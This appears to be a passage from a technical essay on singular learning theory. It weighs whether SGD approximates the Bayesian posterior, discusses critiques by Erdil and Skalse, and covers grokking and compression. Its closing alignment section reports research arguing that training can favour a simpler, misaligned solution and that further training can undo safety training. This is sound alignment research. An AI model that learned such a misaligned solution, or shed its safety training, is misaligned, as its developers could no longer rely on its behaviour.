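Langevin dynamics would not stop in either case. Larsson's averaging argument gives a drift towards the origin, equal to $-2/w_2$ for $K_1$ and $-1/w_2$ for $K_2$, in the time units used earlier for motion along a valley. These drifts grow near the origin, while SGD's drift for $K_1$ shrinks as the cube of the distance to it. For $K_2$ the drift only just balances the outward spread from the noise, as in the two-weight model, but a run still reaches the origin.

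$K_2$ has no smaller learning coefficient for SGD to find, so the second result doesn't show SGD failing to find one. Even the posterior leaves a third of its probability far from the origin at 10,000 examples. The two-well loss is the better counterexample, since $\lambda$ differs between the wells and the difference doesn't affect where SGD ends.

These simulations compare weights across the whole of a space with only one or two weights. In a large network, a point where every example's gradient vanishes in every direction is a special case, because most solutions have some curved directions along which noise can act. These simulations can't show whether that noise can carry a run to the most degenerate weights in a network with millions of dimensions.

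### SGD as diffusion through a porous medium

Max Hennick and Stijn De Baerdemacker, in *Almost Bayesian*, try to bring degeneracy into a theory of real training runs. They start from the distance $R(t)$ that the weights have moved after $t$ steps. For ordinary Brownian motion it grows as $t^{1/2}$. Late in training they find slower growth,

$$R(t) \propto t^{1/d_w} \quad\text{with } d_w > 2.$$

They compare SGD moving through low-loss weights to water seeping through the pores in soil, where dead ends and narrow channels slow it down.

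Physicists describe such motion with two more exponents. The volume of the medium within distance $r$ grows as $r^{d_f}$, and the volume that a walker has explored by time $t$ grows as $t^{d_s/2}$. If the walker explores most of what lies within its reach, then $R^{d_f}$ is proportional to $t^{d_s/2}$, and hence $d_w = 2d_f/d_s$. Hennick and De Baerdemacker put the local learning coefficient in the place of $d_f$:

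$$d_w = \frac{2\lambda}{d_s}.$$

A diffusion coefficient is a squared distance divided by the time needed to cover it. Covering a distance $\xi$ takes a time proportional to $\xi^{d_w}$, so at this length scale

$$D_\xi = \frac{\xi^2}{\xi^{d_w}} = \xi^{\,2-2\lambda/d_s}.$$

If $D_\xi$ is constant within a region and equal in all directions, the Fokker–Planck equation gives a stationary density there proportional to $e^{-\eta L_n(w)/D_\xi}$. This is a Boltzmann distribution with $n\beta = \eta/D_\xi$ and a flat prior. The paper uses a version of the equation with memory of earlier times, which slows the spreading but doesn't change the stationary density. The temperature differs between regions because $D_\xi$ depends on $\lambda$, which varies between them. Raising SGD's density to the power $nD_\xi/\eta$ and multiplying by the prior recovers the ordinary posterior, up to normalisation. The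 paper's interpretation is that the two distributions differ because SGD cannot easily reach some regions to which the posterior gives probability.

Several steps in this argument are weak. The exponent $d_f$ measures how volume grows with distance, whereas $\lambda$ measures how it shrinks as the loss tolerance decreases. In a perfectly flat region of $d$ dimensions, a walker can move freely and $d_f = d$, but $\lambda = 0$.

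The claim that diffusion is equal in all directions has a different problem. The proof assumes that the diffusion matrix is proportional to the Hessian, most of whose eigenvalues are near zero. It shows that a small enough learning rate or a large enough batch brings the diffusion matrix arbitrarily close to a multiple of the identity, but those settings shrink the whole matrix towards zero. The stationary distribution depends on the ratio of noise between directions, which stays the same, so noise proportional to curvature still does not give a Boltzmann distribution.

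The theory also assumes that a stationary state exists. The abstract of the conference version of *Almost Bayesian* qualifies its claim about SGD's local steady state with "if it exists".

### Tests of the diffusion picture

Hennick and De Baerdemacker fitted the power law for $R(t)$ to language models and image classifiers. For three small language models trained for a further 1,000 steps, it explained 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the distance. This supports slow diffusion but not the role of $\lambda$, because they obtained $d_s$ by multiplying the fitted slope by $2\lambda$, so any other value of $\lambda$ would have fit equally well. For ResNet18, trained at a very low learning rate, the fitted exponent was about 0.004. At that exponent, a thousandfold increase in time adds about 3% to the distance, so the network had practically stopped moving.

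To test the link with the posterior, they used the toy moons dataset, which has 512 points in two interlocking crescents. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons from 500 random starts, with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 128, for 200 passes over the data. They estimated the local learning coefficient at the end of each run and discarded runs that had not converged. Most solutions had low estimates. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared each cluster's share of SGD's solutions with its share of the posterior.

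Before correction, SGD favoured one cluster more strongly than the posterior did. After the correction with $\xi = 0.5$, the shares matched closely, with a KL divergence of 0.009 from the posterior's shares to the corrected SGD shares. If two clusters each held half of the posterior, a divergence of that size would mean corrected shares of about 43% and 57%.

But Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose the length scale $\xi$ by computing the divergence for a range of values, rather than predicting it. The theory requires only that $\xi$ be large enough to average over small fluctuations and small enough not to blur real changes in structure. Adjusting one number could often match the shares of two clusters exactly. A close fit is harder to get by accident with more clusters, but a small divergence at a fitted value is still much weaker evidence than the same divergence at a value fixed beforehand.

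The chosen value is also hard to reconcile with their interpretation of the formula for $D_\xi$, that diffusion is faster where $\lambda$ is small. For fixed $d_s$, this is true only if $\xi$ is above 1. At $\xi = 0.5$, raising $2\lambda/d_s$ from 3 to 4 doubles $D_\xi$ from 2 to 4, so the less degenerate region has the faster diffusion and the higher temperature. Whether a given length is above or below 1 depends on the units of distance in weight space, which the argument does not fix.

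The posterior in this test was also an approximation, sampled with SGLD chains that started from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest estimated $\lambda$. Hennick and De Baerdemacker justify these starting points on the grounds that the posterior concentrates around such solutions, but that is a large-$n$ result, and the dataset had 512 points. Each chain collected 1,000 samples, ten steps apart, at a learning rate of 0.00001. If barriers separate the clusters, chains of this length would mostly stay where they began, and the estimated share of the posterior in each cluster would partly reflect the choice of starting points. Langevin sampling can also fail to converge on some degenerate losses, as Hitchcock and Hoogland point out.

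The estimates of $\lambda$ used in the correction are also rough. Each came from a single chain of 400 steps, and the average included the early steps, when the loss is still rising from its starting value. This tends to make the estimates too low. In separate experiments on handwritten digits, Hennick and De Baerdemacker found little correlation between estimated $\lambda$ and the learning rate, whereas Lau and colleagues found lower estimates at higher learning rates in ResNet18. The networks and sampler settings differ, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they leave it unclear how far the learning rate controls the degeneracy of SGD's solutions.

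The moons test compares groups of weights, and only in the part of weight space that SGD had already reached, so even a perfect match would not show that SGD finds the regions where most of the posterior lies. A harder test would fix $\xi$ using one dataset, predict the cluster shares on another, and sample the posterior with chains whose starting points are chosen independently of SGD.

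## Does the distribution explain why trained networks are simple and generalise?

A preference for degenerate weights helps on new data only if those weights compute functions that predict well. Most of the functions that fit a large network's training data would fail elsewhere, yet training tends to find ones that generalise. The argument that singular learning theory explains this has four premises:

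1. SGD ends roughly where the Boltzmann distribution puts its mass.
2. At equal loss, that mass favours weights with a small learning coefficient $\lambda$.
3. Weights with a small $\lambda$ compute a simple function.
4. Simple functions generalise better.

The published summary of Jesse Hoogland's 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* credits the theory with explaining generalisation in this way. On small image tasks, SGD finds roughly the functions that the posterior favours, although in some simple models it ends at different weights. The free energy formula explains why the posterior favours small $\lambda$ when $n$ is large. But even if SGD sampled the posterior exactly, the argument would still need to show that solutions with small $\lambda$ are simple and that simple solutions generalise to new data.

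These links are still needed even though averaged predictions have an excess loss of about $\lambda/n$. The $\lambda$ in that formula belongs to the weights that reproduce the true distribution, so the formula implies that the posterior learns quickly if the truth has a small $\lambda$ in the chosen architecture. It doesn't compare the many functions that fit the same training set, most of which have a high population loss.

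### Simplicity as a short description

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* gives the third premise a precise meaning. Suppose that a sender wants to transmit $n$ examples to a receiver who already knows the network's architecture. The sender first describes one setting of the weights and then sends the data, encoded with that network's predictions. A rougher description of the weights saves bits in the first part of the message and costs bits in the second. The paper proves that if some weights reproduce the true distribution, there is a code whose total length exceeds the ideal by

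$$\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O_p(1).$$

The ideal length is what the sender would need if both sides knew the true distribution in advance. To build the code, the sender and receiver agree on a finite list of networks, spaced so that every possible distribution is within a KL divergence of about $1/n$ of one on the list. They then give the shortest names to the networks for which the largest volume of weights makes nearly the same predictions.

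In this code, a function is simple if many weights compute it accurately enough. The third premise is then true almost by definition, but simplicity now depends on the architecture. The fourth premise becomes the claim that the functions the architecture makes easy to describe are also the ones that occur in the world, and the coding theorem does not support that claim.

The paper also tests the link to compression on the Pythia language models, which have saved versions from throughout training. For models with up to 6.9 billion weights, it rounds every weight to the coarsest grid of allowed values that raises the loss by no more than 0.5. Over a large range of training steps, the number of bits per weight increases linearly with the estimated $\lambda$ ($R^2 = 0.98$).

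This is good evidence that the estimates measure something real at that scale. It is weaker evidence about simplicity at equal loss, because each line follows a single model through training, and both quantities rise as the model learns. The fits also leave out some of the saved versions. A direct test would compare models with the same loss but different values of $\lambda$.

The paper's formula for rounding is also approximate. It predicts that $d$ weights need $\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac1\varepsilon$ bits each to keep the excess loss below $\varepsilon$. The formula comes from comparing the volume of a grid cell with the volume of acceptable weights, but a cell with a small enough volume can still be the wrong shape. For example, if the loss is $w_1^2$ and $w_2$ has no effect, the formula gives 5 bits per weight at $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$. A grid with equal spacing in both directions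 needs about 10, because it has to be fine enough for $w_1$.

### Erdil's objection that counting is enough

Erdil (2023), in *My impression of singular learning theory*, argues that a much simpler calculation already gives the bias towards simplicity. On a computer, the weights have only finitely many possible settings. If $N(f)$ of them compute the function $f$, then adding up their Boltzmann probabilities (with a flat prior) gives

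$$P(f)\propto N(f)\,e^{-n\beta L_n(f)}.$$

A function that depends on only a few bits of the weights leaves the other bits free to vary, so $N(f)$ is large. Conversely, if $N(f)$ is large, specifying $f$ takes few bits beyond the architecture. This argument requires neither infinite data nor algebraic geometry. According to one reply to Erdil, the idea goes back to the 1990s.

Another reply pointed out that the count doesn't rank different weights that compute the same function. Its example was the two-weight model, in which every minimum computes the zero function. Erdil's formula gives a single probability for that function, while singular learning theory assigns more probability to weights near the crossing at $(0,0)$ than to those near $(0,1)$.

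Erdil answered that counting also favours the crossing if we treat nearly identical functions as the same. Suppose that $w_1w_2x$ counts as the zero function whenever $|w_1w_2|$ is below $10^{-6}$, and that both weights lie on a very fine grid between −1 and 1. Then 69% of the settings that count as zero have both weights within 0.1 of the crossing. Erdil overestimated the concentration, though, by putting nearly all of these settings within about 0.001 of the crossing. The correct share is about 7%. The discrete count shows the same slow logarithmic growth as the volume around the crossing.

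He then asked why anyone who wants to understand generalisation needs to know which of the equivalent weights are likely, and said that the extra detail gave him no "novel predictions" about neural networks. The reply was that the location matters when training stops before it reaches a minimum. If both weights are 0.1 too large, a network near $(0,1)$ computes $0.11x$, while one near the crossing computes only $0.01x$, so stopping early does less harm near a degenerate minimum. But this helps only if SGD approaches the degenerate minimum, and another participant in the discussion saw no mechanism that would draw it to such crossings in particular.

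A better answer to Erdil is that $\lambda$ predicts how the ranking of solutions changes with $n$. In his formula, with a fixed set of functions, one function replaces another when the difference in total loss outweighs a constant difference in $\log N(f)$. Singular learning theory replaces that constant with a term that grows like $\log n$, because more data can distinguish functions that less data could not. In the network with two hidden numbers, this growth helped predict the sample size at which the posterior switched between configurations. This quantitative prediction is new, but it concerns the posterior, and SGD never made the switch.

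In practice, nobody can count the parameter settings that compute a given function in a large network, but samplers can estimate the learning coefficient $\lambda$ near a solution.

Erdil doubts that the smooth theory describes anything essential, because networks kept generalising as engineers lowered the numerical precision. This shows that generalisation doesn't depend on how the loss behaves at ever smaller scales. But it isn't evidence against an explanation based on volumes at a finite scale, since rounding should do especially little harm to a network with many nearly equivalent parameter settings.

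He also reports that his account failed a check that bears on the first premise. He calculated the learning rate at which SGD's temperature would match a Bayesian update on all the training data, assuming that the average squared gradient per weight is about $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of weights. The answer was about $2dB/n$. For a language model trained on 20 tokens per weight, this is a tenth of the batch size in tokens, so a batch of a million tokens would need a learning rate of 100,000. Practical learning rates are typically below 0.001. Erdil called the prediction "pretty bad" and concluded that the account lacks something important. He suggests that a much lower learning rate may simply select weights of minimum loss, which may be enough in practice.

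### Skalse's learning machine with the wrong bias

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, accepts that SGD resembles Bayesian sampling but rejects the step from small $\lambda$ to simple functions. He was one of Mingard's co-authors on the comparison between SGD and the posterior. His counterexample is a machine with 15 weights that computes polynomials:

$$f(x)=\theta_1x^4+\theta_2\theta_3x^3+\theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2+\theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x+\theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}.$$

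The only data point is $(1,1)$. Both the constant function 1 and $x^4$ fit it, and the constant seems simpler. Skalse argues that $x^4$ has the smaller $\lambda$, because it leaves more weights free to change without affecting the function. If so, the machine is biased towards the more complicated function, even though it satisfies the assumptions of singular learning theory.

The example needs a correction. If the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients, the sum rule gives $\lambda = 5/2$ for both functions. Only the multiplicity differs, at 11 for $x^4$ and 7 for the constant. The bias is in the direction Skalse describes, but it comes from the logarithmic term.

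A machine with two weights makes the point more cleanly. Let

$$f(x)=ax^2+b^3,$$

with a flat prior on both weights between −2 and 2. If the inputs vary, $\lambda$ is $2/3$ when the true function is $x^2$ and 1 when it is the constant 1. If the only input is $x=1$, both functions fit, and the posterior prefers $x^2$. It gives about 65 times as much probability to fits with $b^3$ within 0.01 of zero, which are nearly $x^2$, as to fits with $b^3$ within 0.01 of one, which are nearly constant. Yet on this data $\lambda$ is $1/2$ at every perfect fit, so here it doesn't detect the preference at all. The preference comes from how the prior over weights translates into a prior over functions, which the free energy formula leaves in its constant term.

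Writing the machine as $a^3x^2+b$ instead reverses the preference, even though both forms can compute exactly the same functions. This illustrates Skalse's main criticism, which is that the general theorems abstract away from the prior and the map from weights to functions, although what a Bayesian learner does with limited data depends on both. He calls the theory's bound on generalisation error "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand", because it implies good predictions only if the learner's prior suits the problem.

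He also does not think that the limit of infinite data can help explain generalisation. Classical learning theory already shows that a learner with a suitably limited range of functions approaches its best possible error as data accumulate. The puzzle is why networks generalise well from few examples relative to the number of functions they can express.

### What the replies concede and defend

In his reply, Murfet agreed that $\lambda$ is not Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. He describes $\lambda$ as the number of bits needed to refine weights that are already almost right. One can design a machine in which this refinement takes few bits near a function that people find complicated.

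Murfet then split the puzzle into two questions. The first is how models with more weights than data can generalise at all, when criteria such as the BIC suggest they should not. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering this, apart from doubts about the large-$n$ limit, the variance condition and the gap between SGD and the posterior. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people care about. He wrote that the theory doesn't currently answer this, because any answer must involve facts specific to neural networks. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism, and later added a note to his post directing readers to Murfet's comment.

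What Murfet claims for the theory is a reduction of the problem. The expected loss of a single draw from the posterior is about

$$L_0+\frac{\lambda+\nu}{n},$$

where $L_0$ is the loss of the best weights and $\nu$ is the singular fluctuation. Explaining why networks generalise then means explaining why all three quantities are small for networks on natural data. Murfet said at the time that he saw the theory's main value in understanding phase transitions and emerging structure. That is a more modest claim than the one in the summary of Hoogland's talk.

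Other replies argued that Skalse's polynomials are unlike real networks. A ReLU network with one input computes a function made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the breakpoint between them has no effect, so moving it along the line doesn't change the function. Simpler functions therefore leave more directions in which the weights can vary without changing the function. If a network with three hidden neurons generated the data, a network with four has a spare neuron whose weights can vary in several ways, which lowers $\lambda$. The weights don't have this freedom if fitting the data takes all four neurons.

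Skalse accepts that small $\lambda$ and simplicity probably go together in neural networks, but he says this is an extra assumption about the architecture. The argument from spare neurons also assumes that small networks describe the world well.

There is a general reason to expect some connection. Let $C(f)$ be the Kolmogorov complexity of a function, $C(M)$ that of the architecture together with its prior, and $P(f)$ the prior probability of the weights that compute $f$. One way to specify $f$ is to describe the architecture and then identify $f$ among the functions it can compute, so

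$$C(f)\le C(M)-\log_2P(f)+\text{constant}.$$

A function that fills a thousandth of weight space thus needs only about 10 bits to describe beyond those that describe the architecture. If the architecture is simple, a function with large volume must have a short description, but a simple function can still occupy a tiny volume. Polynomial fitting obeys the same bound and can still generalise badly, a point made in the reply that gave this argument. The bound also doesn't rule out Skalse's example, because 1 and $x^4$ both have very short descriptions and the unknown constants can be larger than the difference in length.

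Skalse's own explanation has the same gap. Skalse argues that simple functions fill exponentially more of a neural network's weight space than complex ones, and that SGD samples functions roughly in proportion to their volume. If both claims are true, they account for much of the observed behaviour without $\lambda$. But the bound only sets an upper limit on the volume of complex functions, and doesn't explain why useful simple functions fill so much of the space. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, commented that Skalse's explanation could count as learning theory for singular models, and that researchers could relate it to $\lambda$.

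### Near-ties at the noise floor

The disagreement so far is mostly about exact symmetries and infinite data. In practical training with a constant learning rate, however, gradient noise keeps the loss fluctuating above its minimum, and SGD cannot reliably distinguish weights whose losses differ by much less than these fluctuations. Approximately flat directions then matter as much as exactly flat ones.

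A model with no singularities can behave like a highly singular one at a given temperature. For example, a regular model might have a million weights, with curvature 1 in 1,000 directions and $10^{-9}$ in the rest. Its $\lambda$ is exactly 500,000 because every direction has some curvature. But with a Gaussian prior of variance 1 and the temperature of 0.0005 from the earlier SGD example, the Boltzmann distribution has an average excess loss of about 501 times the temperature, as if $\lambda$ were 501.

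Stopping early has a similar effect. After 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent has hardly moved the weights along directions with curvature far below 0.001. These directions add little to the effective number of parameters, whether or not they are exactly flat.

This makes the volume argument more relevant to real training and exact singularities less relevant. The relevant quantity is the volume of good weights at the scale of the noise, which can differ from the limit that defines $\lambda$. This fits Erdil's view that a finite resolution is enough.

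Even when weights can't be told apart, training may not visit all of them. In a direction with curvature 0.001, a Boltzmann distribution at this temperature would spread over a distance of about 0.7, but SGD spreads over only about 0.02 if the gradient noise is proportional to the curvature. A run that stops early also stays close to its starting value in such directions. In both cases the starting point can matter more than the volume.

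### Grokking

Grokking allows a more direct test, because the same run first reaches a memorising solution and then, often much later, a generalising one. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen and colleagues, 2026) studies this in networks that learn to add two numbers modulo a prime $p$.

The networks have $K$ hidden neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of its inputs. The input has $2p$ entries, which mark the two numbers to add, and the output has $p$ entries, one for each possible answer. The networks therefore have $3pK$ weights.

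For the generalising solution, Cullen and colleagues count the directions in which the weights of a neuron can change its contribution to the output. A neuron has $3p$ weights, but multiplying its input weights by $\alpha$ and dividing its output weights by $\alpha^2$ changes nothing. That leaves $3p-1$ directions per neuron. If all the neurons contribute in unrelated ways, and the network is not too wide, then

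$$\lambda_{\text{general}}=\tfrac12K(3p-1).$$

For memorisation, they assume that the input weights stay at their random starting values and only the output weights learn. The loss is then quadratic in the output weights, and $\lambda$ is half the number of directions in which these weights affect the training predictions. For widths above $2p-1$ but far below $p^2$, $\lambda$ is between $\frac12p(2p-1)$ and $\frac12pK$.

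With $p=53$ and $K=1024$, the values from their main experiment, the formulas give:

| Solution | Formula | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, lower limit | $\frac12p(2p-1)$ | 2,782.5 |
| Memorising, upper limit | $\frac12pK$ | 27,136 |
| Generalising, all neurons distinct | $\frac12K(3p-1)$ | 80,896 |

The generalising solution has the larger coefficient, whereas the explanation needs it to have the smaller one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the memorising values describe a smaller model with frozen input weights. Cullen and colleagues also note that a trained network may use fewer than $K$ distinct neurons, which would lower its $\lambda$. The generalising solution's $\lambda$ would fall below the upper memorising value only with at most 343 distinct neurons, and below the lower value only with at most 35. In the paper's measurements of final networks, the estimated $\lambda$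 grows in proportion to the width, so the number of distinct neurons doesn't appear to be fixed.

The evidence for a lower $\lambda$ after grokking therefore comes from the measured curves, which Cullen and colleagues averaged over 100 random seeds. Training accuracy rose almost at once. The estimated $\lambda$ climbed to a peak and then fell, while accuracy on new data rose sharply and training accuracy barely changed. The $\lambda$ curve resembled that of the loss on new data, even though $\lambda$ was estimated from training data alone.

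This matches the argument's prediction that, at nearly equal training performance, the solution with the lower estimate generalises better. But the trace of the Hessian, an ordinary measure of total curvature, peaked and fell along with $\lambda$ through the transition. The two separated only after the network had generalised, when $\lambda$ kept falling and the trace began to rise. The experiment therefore cannot show that degeneracy, rather than curvature, marks the change to a generalising solution. The absolute values are also uncertain, because changing only the tether strength and the sampler's step size changed the estimate for the same trained network by orders of magnitude.

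Cullen and colleagues separate which solution the posterior prefers from when SGD moves to it. They use $\lambda$ to compare solutions on a fixed training set and don't treat training steps as extra data. This avoids the difficulty that grokking poses for the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. If the posterior already favours the generalising solution while the network is still memorising, the delay must come from the dynamics of SGD. They leave those dynamics to experiment and describe a complete theoretical link between the posterior and SGD as an open problem.

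### What follows for AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems try to do what people want. Current methods mostly work through training data, such as examples of good answers or human ratings of a model's responses. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that these methods give developers no firm assurance, because networks with the same training performance can compute their answers in different ways and so behave differently in new situations.

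For example, if the cheese had been in the top-left corner of every training maze in the cheese experiment, the mouse would have earned the same reward by going to the corner as by going to the cheese. Only a maze with the cheese elsewhere would show which policy the network had learned. A preference for small $\lambda$ would probably favour the corner policy, because its estimated $\lambda$ was lower.

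More precise training data may not be enough either. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a case where the intended behaviour is the unique minimum of the population loss, but a simpler, misaligned solution has almost as low a loss. Suppose an unusual situation arises once in 10,000 examples, and ignoring it adds 10 to the log-loss each time. This raises the average loss by 0.001. If handling the situation correctly raises $\lambda$ by 1,000, the solution that ignores it has lower free energy, counting only its main terms, until there are about 16.6 million examples. They add that compressing a model for use on phones or robots could make the problem worse, since compression gives up some accuracy for lower complexity.

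The same preference can also help. In some of the regression transformers, ridge regression had the smaller estimated $\lambda$, and it was the solution that also worked on new hidden vectors. Whether people want the low-$\lambda$ solution depends on which regularity they intended the network to learn, and that can't be inferred from $\lambda$.

Watanabe points out that the role of a parameter in a singular model is not uniquely determined, so developers cannot tell by inspecting the parameters whether learning has followed their intention. He also regards degeneracy as an advantage for building AI, because under Bayesian learning it lowers both the free energy and the error on new data. These views are compatible because degeneracy can improve average predictions on data like the training data without determining what the model does on other data.

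Proponents see this uncertainty as the reason to study how data, the geometry of the loss and behaviour are related. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that a little further training can undo current safety training, which suggests to them that safety training changes networks only superficially. They hope that better theory will let researchers find the structures behind a behaviour and choose data that produce the structures they want. Hoogland compares the situation to early steam engines, which engineers built by trial and error. As the engines grew more powerful, engineers needed a science of heat to prevent disasters.

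Critics can answer that machine learning has advanced a great deal with very little theory of this kind, and that practical alignment methods may continue to improve in the same way. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that experience under ordinary conditions may be a poor guide to how powerful systems will behave in unfamiliar ones. Skalse agrees that understanding what networks are biased towards would be very useful for alignment, but would seek that understanding by studying the map from weights to functions. He also expects that differences between architectures could strongly affect whether a model learns to pursue goals, and general theorems about singular models don't address such differences.

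Another doubt is whether anyone can understand models well enough in time. Some researchers would rather work on safeguards around deployed models and on policy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite recent success in finding interpretable structure inside large language models, but concede that the understanding that safety requires may be unattainable.
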